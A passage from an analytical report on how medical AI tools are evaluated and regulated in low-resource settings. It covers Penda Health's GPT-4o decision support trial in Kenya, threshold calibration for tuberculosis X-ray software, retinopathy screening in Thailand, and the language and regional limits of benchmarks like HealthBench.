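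Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background from January 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each time the officer finishes a field of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

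- Green, for no concerns, appears as a tick.
- Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- Red, for serious concerns, opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can still leave everything as it was.

Penda adapted the model by writing instructions for it, not by training it on Kenyan records. The instructions describe Penda's clinics, summarise clinical guidelines and give examples of alerts in each colour. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Early drafts of the instructions produced so many red alerts about incomplete patient histories that Penda relaxed the threshold. The thresholds therefore partly reflect what Penda can expect of its staff, and another clinic network would have to set its own.

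In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes treating a four-month-old boy. Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert pointed to his raised heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a first month to get used to it, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer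 treatment error per 14.

These figures imply that, without the tool, about 35% of visits involved a diagnostic error and about 57% a treatment error. *Editor's Pick*, a short review from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that these unusually high rates may have inflated the reductions in errors. If the physicians counted many small lapses as errors, avoiding 29,000 treatment errors a year, as the researchers expected Penda to do, could benefit patients much less than it appears.

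When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. The physicians saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write more could improve the ratings without improving the care. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians.

Penda phoned patients after eight days, but about 60% of the answers were missing. Among those who replied, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool did not feel better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Patients who wanted an antibiotic and got one may be content even if they didn't need it, so patients' reports can make bad prescribing look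 good.

The study also tested a management campaign along with the tool. In the first month, officers often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then coached its staff, praised the clinics that used the tool well, and showed each officer how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. Among officers with the tool, that share fell from 35–40% of visits to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among the others, for whom the tool logged alerts without showing them. A clinic that bought the software without the campaign might see little change.

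The headline figures still spread widely. Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* against celebrating before the evidence was complete.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial that measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). Between 22 April and 16 July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the analysis. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board had decided that the tool was outside its remit, although its newer guideline on medical software might now lead to a different decision.

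The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

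Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. The researchers estimate the true effect to be between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

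The trial was more independent than the 2025 study because the Gates Foundation paid for it and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis. But two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and advice to develop the tool.

Earlier use of the tool may also have affected the comparison group. The trial began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, in the same network, so some officers in the group without the tool had presumably just spent weeks using it. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool gradually learned to avoid triggering red alerts. If that habit lasted, it would have made the two groups more alike and hidden some of the tool's effect.

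### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions

In the raw counts, patients did slightly worse with the tool (odds ratio about 1.08), but after adjustment they appeared to do better. Both results can be correct because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
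| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where more treatments fail anyway. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results.

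The actual imbalance was large. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. The split was 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware. In the 2025 rollout, Penda had divided the staff within each clinic, but the trial does not seem to have done so. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation, although each estimate is very uncertain. The adjustment also accounts for individual officers, so a few officers whose patients often came back could have affected the raw count.

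The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model and is still consistent with the tool having no effect. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That number is the reduction in adjusted odds, and listeners would be unlikely to guess that more treatments failed with the tool than without it. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from the University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers are based, gives only the raw percentages, so its readers don't see the possible benefit in the adjusted figure.

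### Notes, prescriptions and serious harm

The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the notes more highly when officers had the tool. The odds of approval were 74% higher for the recorded diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. However, officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been grading the model's writing.

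More direct measures of care did not detectably change. Among patients with fever, officers used antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. Agweyu and colleagues also found no clear difference in malaria prescriptions, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or the care of malnourished children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest improvements. Still, regulators would be going beyond this evidence if they accepted better notes as proof of better treatment.

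Spending on antibiotics averaged $3.85 per patient without the tool and about 15 US cents less with it. The model's fees were four cents per patient, which excludes the cost of the record system, the engineers and the training. The researchers did not plan this cost analysis in advance. They suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, but the press release states this as fact.

During the trial, 27 patients were admitted to hospital and six died, and independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. Among the patients analysed, 14 with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted. The confidence interval for the odds of either outcome with the tool runs from less than a third to almost twice the odds without it, so the comparison provides little information about rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in the abstract, but regulators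 should rely on their more careful discussion, where they note that the trial was too small to detect rare severe events and that they had not decided beforehand how much extra harm would be acceptable.

### What the officers did with red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, along with what the officer did after each one.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
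| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

91.8% of the advice was safe or mostly safe, and 4.2% was unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 284 of these 1,000 decisions justified and the other 716 unjustified.

Only 232 officers ignored the advice, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from officers who followed it fully or in part. In most of these cases, the officer probably took up only some of what the panel thought necessary. The panel considered only 82 pieces of advice neutral or unsafe, so bad advice cannot explain many of the unjustified decisions.

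The panel may have been too harsh in some cases, because its members read only the record, while the officer had seen the patient and may have had reasons that nobody wrote down. The sample also leaves out the ordinary visits in which officers did well, since red alerts arise where the notes already look wrong. Even if half of the 716 judgements were mistaken, the officers' decisions would still look worse than the model's advice.

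Accepting bad advice matters more for safety than rejecting good advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports how often officers accepted bad advice from the first version of the tool. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Officers fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 (58%). Where an officer's own notes contained a safety risk, the tool's advice led the officer to reduce it in only 22% of cases. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm from the bad advice.

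The comparison between 58% and 22% probably exaggerates how persuasive bad advice is. When the researchers reviewed the cases of major concern, they found that many were omissions. For example, the model had endorsed a wrong treatment that was already in the officer's notes, so an officer who followed the advice was keeping to the original plan. The human check still fails in such cases, but because the officer and the model share a mistake, which the same officer will rarely catch on a second look.

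Staff feedback didn't reveal these problems. Obong'o and colleagues found that 99.5% of officers' ratings of the first version were positive over a period that included the safety study. A hospital that judged the tool by its users' opinions would have missed the 7.8%.

A green tick does not guarantee that the treatment is correct. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended with a green tick on treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red alert. An officer who relaxes on seeing green would be relying on the tool when nobody is checking it.

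These results weaken the assumption that human review makes a tool safe. The officers stopped 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations (42%) from affecting the final notes. Review was therefore only a partial safeguard, and the low number of harmful outcomes in these studies owes more to the quality of most of the advice. Brazil's medium risk level rests on the same assumption about human review. Clinical officers in Nairobi have less training than Brazilian radiologists, so the figures do not apply directly to Brazil, but a Brazilian hospital could measure how often its own doctors catch errors.

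Unresolved red alerts halved once Penda started coaching, which showed that managers can change how staff respond. But the coaching pushed officers towards agreeing with the tool. Clinics that reward staff for clearing red alerts will benefit more from its good advice but will probably catch less of its bad advice. Brazil's council, which bars targets that subordinate a doctor's conduct, might well object to ranking staff this way. A better measure would count both the good advice that staff reject and the bad advice they accept. The records that Mexico's guideline requires of hospitals would supply most of the data.

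### How many patients a trial needs

The researchers planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which required about 9,000 patients. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, so detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, close to what the adjusted result suggests, would take about 40,000 on the same assumptions.

Hospital admissions and deaths are even rarer, at three or four per 1,000 patients in this trial. Outside statisticians told the team that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial and chief AI officer at its sponsor, the health organisation PATH, told NPR it would take about 139,000. At the trial's pace of enrolment, the same 16 clinics would need more than three years to recruit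 enough patients.

The model was long out of date by the time the trial was published. The trial used GPT-4o, and OpenAI says that performance on HealthBench, its own test of medical conversations, doubled from GPT-4o to o3, which was already available during the trial. Penda preferred GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and officers ignore advice that comes too late. Publication then took almost another year. The delay was longer for *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, November 2026), an observational study from Nigeria that tested ChatGPT-3.5, a model from 2022.

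Rules that demand proof of fewer deaths for each version of a tool would therefore keep nearly all such tools out of clinics, or lead regulators to ignore the rules. Accepting test scores alone would be the opposite mistake. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Researchers can quickly repeat such a test for a new model, but it doesn't measure what an officer does with the answer, and much of the value at Penda was lost at that step.

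A workable rule would probably require different evidence for a new tool, for later changes to its model, and for rare harms. The maker would run one trial of the whole system, including the staff who will use it, with a limit on extra harm set in advance. When it changed the model, it would run the new one on stored visits and have local physicians rate the advice, as they did for the red alerts. Post-market surveillance would pool reports from many clinics to detect rare harms, because no single trial will find them.

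Regulators would also have to know when the model changes. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda can replace GPT-4o with another model, and the officers might notice only that the advice is different. If the reporting duty falls on companies, as it does in South Africa, regulators might not learn that a hospital has replaced the model on its own.

### Beyond private clinics in Nairobi

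Penda is an unusual place to test a tool because its clinics have laboratories, pharmacies, regular audits and a digital record dating from 2017. Earlier automatic reminders and other quality work had also raised its adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation and those whom researchers could not contact afterwards, and only 1.5% of the patients it analysed were over 55.

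Agweyu and colleagues think that high standards at Penda left less room for improvement, and that the tool might help more in poorer clinics. That is plausible, but other evidence suggests it might help less. The model receives only what the officer types, and many public clinics still work on paper or have unreliable connections. Even at Penda, officers told Obong’o and colleagues that network failures delayed the advice. They also said that the first version recommended medicines that are not available in Kenya and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. In the safety study, the model treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. It also interpreted "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Such mistakes would be more common in a network that had not adjusted the model's instructions for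 its own staff.

No later trial seems to have tested advice to health workers in African public clinics, though *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot in China. Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring AI Consult to health systems around the world, so governments may have to decide whether to adopt it before anyone has run such a trial.

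A public clinic could start with the silent mode that Penda used for its comparison group, running the tool for a few weeks without showing staff the alerts. Local physicians would then check a sample of the advice against the patients' records. This would expose nobody to bad advice, require little beyond the physicians' time, and show whether the tool's instructions fit the clinic's medicines, equipment and shorthand. It would not show how staff respond to the alerts, so the clinic would still need to track that after switching them on. Kenya's health ministry could run the same test on the advice function it planned for TaifaCare.

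## Tuberculosis and eye-screening software: testing and adjusting tools locally

The Nairobi researchers needed a panel of physicians to judge AI Consult's advice. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is much easier to check, because it gives each image a score and a laboratory can establish who has the disease. Researchers have tested the same products in several countries and found that a product that is good at telling sick people from healthy ones in one country is usually good at it elsewhere, but the cutoff score clinics should use varies from place to place, and sometimes from one X-ray machine to the next.

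### From a score to a laboratory test

Each product gives an X-ray a score from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. A higher score means the image looks more like tuberculosis, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of disease. The tuberculosis programme chooses a threshold, and health workers ask everyone who scores above it for sputum. A laboratory then tests the sputum for the bacterium, often with a molecular test called Xpert, so the software affects who gets tested but not who gets treated.

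Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis who score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of people without it who score below. Lowering the threshold detects more people with the disease but also sends more people without it for unnecessary tests.

WHO (2021) recommended that programmes may use software instead of human readers to interpret chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. It covers screening (looking for tuberculosis among people who have not sought care) and triage (sorting patients who come to a clinic). WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports that an expert group compared three products with human readers, without knowing the brands, and found little difference in accuracy. Other brands qualify only if an outside test finds them no worse than those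 three. The group did not know whether the software works on X-ray film, which some poorer clinics still use.

In June 2025 WHO approved six software products for detecting TB, after the diagnostics organisation FIND ran an independent evaluation in Geneva (EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reprints the announcement). That August, WHO (2025) updated its accuracy targets for screening tests, which had required at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum specificity for a high-sensitivity screening test as 60%.

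WHO has approved the software but advises each programme to set its own threshold and then keep checking the software against laboratory results. In 2021 it published a toolkit for this, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. A programme collects local X-rays with laboratory results, and an online tool calculates how many cases each threshold would miss and what the follow-up tests would cost.

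### Why there is no single right threshold

Suppose a team X-rays 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. At a threshold with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the team finds 90 of them. It also sends 2,970 of the 9,900 healthy people for a test, for a total of 3,060 tests. At a higher threshold, with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, it finds 80 people and needs 1,565 tests. At the lower threshold, the team therefore finds ten more people but uses 1,495 more tests, or about 150 for each additional person found.

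The same two thresholds look very different where the disease is more common.

| People with tuberculosis per 10,000 | Found and tests at 90% / 70% | Found and tests at 80% / 85% | Extra tests per extra person found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 found, 3,060 tests | 80 found, 1,565 tests | 150 |
| 500 | 450 found, 3,300 tests | 400 found, 1,825 tests | 30 |
| 1,500 | 1,350 found, 3,900 tests | 1,200 found, 2,475 tests | 10 |

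The last row resembles triage in a clinic, where WHO expects 10–20% of patients to have the disease. There the lower threshold is an easy choice. (In practice the accuracy would change too, because clinic patients tend to have more advanced disease.)

The budget matters as much as the disease rate. Suppose the laboratory can run only 1,565 tests. With the lower threshold, the team uses them up after screening about 5,100 people and finds 46 cases. With the higher threshold, it can screen all 10,000 people and find 80 cases. A team limited by laboratory capacity therefore finds more patients with the less sensitive setting, as long as it can afford the additional X-rays. Cheaper tests would make the lower threshold more favorable again, and WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* recommends several ways to make testing cheaper or easier, such as testing samples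 from several people together.

Real figures are worse than those in the example. In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) tested version 7 of CAD4TB, a Dutch product, on 501 South Africans with tuberculosis and 938 without. The participants came from earlier community screening studies. The researchers then modelled a population of 10,000 people, 1% of whom had the disease.

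| Strategy | Xpert tests | Cases found | People wrongly diagnosed | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone, no software | 10,000 | 65 | 198 | $4,698 |
| Threshold 5 | 5,545 | 59 | 109 | $3,745 |
| Threshold 24 | 2,987 | 50 | 58 | $2,940 |
| Threshold 50, the maker's setting | 1,082 | 40 | 20 | $2,207 |

At threshold 5 the software caught 90% of cases, but its specificity was only 45%. The programme would still find only 59 of the 100 people with TB, because Xpert misses about a third of cases in this model. Xpert also gives some false positives, and because so few people have the disease, these outnumber the correct diagnoses.

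The average cost per case, in the last column, is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. It is lowest at the highest threshold because the programme stops looking for the cases that are hard to find. Moving from threshold 24 to threshold 5 would cost about $74,000 more and find nine more people, or roughly $8,300 for each additional person. A health ministry has to decide whether that is worth paying. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out people infected by missed patients, so it understates the value of a lower threshold.

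### The same software in different places

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compares 12 software products on X-rays from South Africa's national survey of 2017–19. The sample included 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis and 516 without. The measure of comparison was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a product gives a random person with tuberculosis a higher score than a random person without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect product would have an AUC of 1.

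Lunit, a South Korean product, and Nexus, from a South African company that uses a Google model, both scored 0.90. Seven others scored between 0.84 and 0.88, and three did clearly worse. At thresholds that detected about 90% of cases, specificity was 68% for Lunit and 56% for CAD4TB. The weakest product, RADIFY, also comes from a South African company, and at 70% specificity it detected 43% of cases, compared with almost 90% for Lunit. A company's home country therefore doesn't reliably predict how well its software works there.

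The thresholds differed much more than the rankings. At a threshold of 0.5, halfway up the scale, Nexus caught 89% of cases, while two other products caught less than half. The score at which the same version of CAD4TB reached about 90% sensitivity also varied greatly between places.

| People screened | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Patients in Bangladesh, in an earlier study by Qin's group | 50 |
| Lesotho's national survey | 9 |
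| Five community studies in South Africa | 5 |
| South Africa's national survey | 3 |

With the Bangladeshi threshold, the software would have caught only 64% of the cases in the South African survey. An evaluation in Vietnam had found thresholds at which three products caught more than 95% of cases, but the same thresholds caught only 83%, 76% and 66% in the South African sample.

People who come to a clinic are usually sicker than those a survey team finds at home, so their X-rays look worse. The X-ray equipment matters too. In *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone*, Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026) screened 20,023 adults with CAD4TB, using a stationary X-ray system in South Africa and a portable one in Lesotho. The scores depended so heavily on the equipment that they had to reset their thresholds early in the trial. Even then,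 9% of people in South Africa scored above the threshold, compared with 30% in Lesotho. The Lesotho group was also older and included more former miners, so the X-ray equipment probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

A software update can have a similar effect. In preliminary results from the Stop TB Partnership, an international tuberculosis organisation, version 6 of CAD4TB caught 97% of cases at a threshold of 50, while version 7 caught 90% at the same threshold. Version 7 was better overall, but a clinic that installed it and kept the old threshold would have missed more patients.

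How researchers choose their samples also distorts the figures. Qin and colleagues left out people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray, because the survey never tested their sputum. They warn that their sensitivity and specificity estimates are both probably too high. They are right about sensitivity, since some of the people left out will have had tuberculosis. But specificity is more likely to be too low, because the sample lacks thousands of healthy people with clear X-rays whom the software would have correctly classified as negative.

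Sung and colleagues' study in Uganda, a low-income country, included people with no symptoms and clear X-rays. Among the 45,758 people in their accuracy analysis, they estimated 90% sensitivity and 84% specificity for the Indian product qXR at a threshold of 0.1. They did not test people who scored below 0.1 for tuberculosis, and assumed that one in 1,000 of them had it. If the true figure were three in 1,000, sensitivity would be about 75%.

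No comparison of products on this scale seems to have come from Latin America, although PAHO has offered training there on choosing a threshold. Until somebody publishes local results, a programme in Peru or Brazil would be using thresholds from populations with quite different rates of HIV and past tuberculosis.

### HIV, age and old scars

In Scott and colleagues' study, CAD4TB did worse for people with HIV (an AUC of 0.76, against 0.85 for those without), people over 55 (0.76 against 0.85) and people who had had tuberculosis before (0.77 against 0.84). Qin and colleagues also found lower accuracy in people with HIV for most products, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The two studies do not really conflict, because Qin's sample included only 65 people with both HIV and tuberculosis, compared with 141 in Scott's, and could easily have missed a real difference.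 Scott and colleagues point out that older people and people with HIV are also more likely to die of the disease, so missing a case in these groups does more harm.

Setting a separate threshold for each group helps only a little. When Sung and colleagues set thresholds by age and sex, sensitivity rose from 75.0% to 76.9% with no change in specificity. In people with past tuberculosis, old scars look like new disease. To catch 90% of cases among them, qXR needed a threshold at which its specificity was 33%, half its specificity in everyone else. At that threshold the software avoids only about a third of the laboratory tests, so a programme might as well test all former patients directly.

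Mining areas have a similar problem with silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. *The Case for Local AI Development*, a 2026 article on former miners in southern Africa, reports that the best product scored above 0.98 at telling diseased lungs from normal ones. Its score fell to 0.81 at identifying tuberculosis among patients with tuberculosis, silicosis or both. A regulator who saw only the higher score would have no reason to suspect the drop.

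### Manila: a threshold that fits the laboratory

Few programmes can run a full calibration study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that Médecins Sans Frontières used in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. The team ran CAD4TB on 641 X-rays from earlier in the project, when radiologists on site had sent 35% of people for a test. At a threshold of 27, the software would have referred the same share. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

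The city's laboratory could handle about 30 samples a day from the project, which screened up to 87 people. Within two weeks the software was sending too many, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later it looked at the results by score and found that only 1.5% of samples from people scoring 28 to 31 were positive. It moved the threshold to 32. On the data collected so far, this would have saved 402 tests and missed seven of 340 cases. The threshold of 60 that the team took to be the maker's recommendation would have missed 88 of them, or 26%. (The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, which is only the loss between 50 and 60.)

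Over the year, the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 with tuberculosis. Staff trusted the software more once they had seen these figures and knew they could change the threshold.

The method controls the laboratory's workload well but cannot measure sensitivity. People who scored below the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms, so the 340 cases leave out anyone with a low score and no symptoms. The sensitivity of 96–97% that Carnimeo and colleagues report applies only to people the software had already flagged. The team also lacked reliable HIV data, so it could not check whether the threshold suited people with HIV.

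### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. Thailand has about 1,500 eye doctors for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, and half of the doctors work in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Nurses elsewhere photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away for grading. The same 2019 paper compared a Google model with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the national programme, all good enough to grade. The model caught 97% of the cases that needed a specialist and the graders caught 74%, though the model raised slightly more false alarms.

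For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using a deep learning model that screens for diabetic retinopathy at 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. In the first six months, the model rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to read. Only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken properly, and in brighter rooms the pupil shrinks and the image comes out dim. The study required nurses to refer patients with a rejected image to a specialist, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. For some patients this meant a long trip and a day off work, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed screening.

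The model was accurate despite these problems. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, published in 2022, reports on 7,940 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model caught 91% of cases that threatened sight, compared with 85% for retina specialists reading the same photographs. Specificity was about 95% for both. However, almost a third of the patients needed a referral because of eye disease, an unreadable image or poor sight, a workload that a hospital would find hard to predict from accuracy figures alone.

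The difficulties at the clinics are over, but the wider rollout is still at an early stage. Google has licensed the model to Perceptra, a Thai company, and is working with the health ministry on research into implementation and cost-effectiveness. Perceptra plans a million screenings over ten years, or about 100,000 a year, in a country that by its own count has more than six million people with diabetes. The model has screened over 600,000 patients worldwide, as The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* reports, but no figure for Thailand's public hospitals seems to be available. A registered study of 34,500 people is meant to compare AI screening with screening by staff (Veeva's *Expansion of integrated AI solution for diabetic retinopathy screening in Thailand*), but no results seem to have been published.

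### What to test once and what to test again

| Step | Where | Cost of the local part |
|---|---|---|
| Compare products on images their makers have not seen | Once for the world, and again for each new version | None |
| Set the threshold from stored local X-rays with laboratory results | Each country and type of X-ray machine | Staff time and the software |
| Run a new accuracy study, where no such X-rays exist | Each country, for the people it plans to screen | About $19,000 in clinics; about $290,000 in communities |
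| Match referrals to what the laboratory or hospital can handle | Each programme | Routine records, plus any extra equipment and staff |
| Count rejected images and watch how staff use the tool | Each clinic, or a sample of them | A few weeks of staff time |

A small regulator gains nothing by repeating comparisons of products that others have already done. FIND keeps a collection of chest X-rays for independent tests, described in *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2025). A country that relies on foreign approvals, as South Africa does, could use a comparison based on these X-rays to rule out weak products. An international body should update the comparison, because makers release new versions faster than most ministries could test them.

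The two study costs in the table are rough calculations. Under WHO's method, a programme needs about 138 people with confirmed tuberculosis to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. If 1% of a community has the disease, the programme must screen about 13,800 people to find that many, and give all of them an Xpert test, including those with low scores. Using Scott and colleagues' costs of about $4 for an X-ray with a reading and $17 for an Xpert test, the total is about $290,000. In clinics where 15% of patients have the disease, 920 people would be enough, at about $19,000. Neither total includes research staff, transport or extra cultures. The clinic study would not show which threshold to use in the community, because one that suits coughing patients is likely to be too high for people who look healthy. A programme that wants a separate figure for people with HIV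 needs another 138 cases among them.

Few tuberculosis programmes will spend $290,000 to choose a threshold score for the software. A screening campaign would not produce the necessary data as a by-product either. Reither and colleagues' campaign cost about $393,000, or $20 a person, and the software-only approach found 72 cases.

Countries that have held a national tuberculosis survey with digital X-rays can have a technician run each new version of the software on the stored images. The X-rays and laboratory tests are already paid for. Qin and colleagues used this method, and Reither and colleagues reset their thresholds using earlier surveys that had similar X-ray machines. Old surveys become less useful as clinics replace their machines and fewer people have untreated HIV, so a ministry would need to add recent images from time to time.

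Thai clinics could have discovered their lighting problem with a small trial. A nurse using the camera and software on 50 patients would have seen within days that the model was rejecting one image in five. No regulator in the countries covered here clearly requires such a trial before a clinic starts using an imaging tool, though it is probably the cheapest test on the list.

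## Testing medical language models in local languages

Clinics that import software for reading X-rays have to reset its threshold. Language models pose a further problem, because their answers can change with the language that patients and staff use. Most tests of these models' medical knowledge are in English, so a good score on them can mislead a clinic that works in Swahili, Vietnamese or Portuguese.

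Many clinics use more than one language. When Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) let Rwandan clinicians choose a language for answering health workers' questions in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, doctors preferred English and nurses preferred Kinyarwanda. Local shorthand and drug names also cause errors. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of the first version of AI Consult at Penda, physicians found invented content in 3.4% of visits, most often because of a misread abbreviation or drug name.

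The right diagnosis and treatment also vary by place. A fever is far more likely to be caused by malaria in Lagos than in Boston. Chloroquine still cures malaria in parts of Central America, but Nigeria's guidelines prohibit it for the most dangerous type of the disease.

A single score can hide three separate problems. The model may be less accurate in the local language, its advice may contradict national guidelines, or its refusals and warnings may differ between languages.

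### HealthBench as an imported test

OpenAI built HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria, such as telling the user to seek emergency care, and gave each one a number of points. A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets.

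The physicians come from many places, but the criteria reflect their judgement rather than any one country's guidelines. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) sorts the 5,000 conversations by how well they fit Japan. In its examples, the advice on vaccines before travel suits Japan without changes, but a criterion for a suicidal user may call for a US or Russian hotline number. An answer with the correct Japanese or Kenyan number would then lose points.

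HealthBench's criteria are all in English, even for conversations in other languages. In exploratory checks, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers, and that translating the criteria into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' average. Part of any gap in HealthBench scores between languages may therefore come from how answers are graded. A patient in Lima who asks a question in Spanish may not be able to read the higher-scoring English answer.

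Kenyan researchers Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench relies too much on expert opinion, is regionally biased and covers few tropical diseases. They propose scoring answers against clinical guidelines instead. They worked from public documents and ran no tests, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, so the size of the problem is unknown.

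Expert opinion and guidelines may disagree less than the critics fear. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) examines the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench based on clinicians' own chats. It finds that authoritative guidelines support 881 of them (89%) and contradict only 28. This is reassuring about the physicians' judgement, but a Kenyan clinic may have to follow different guidelines.

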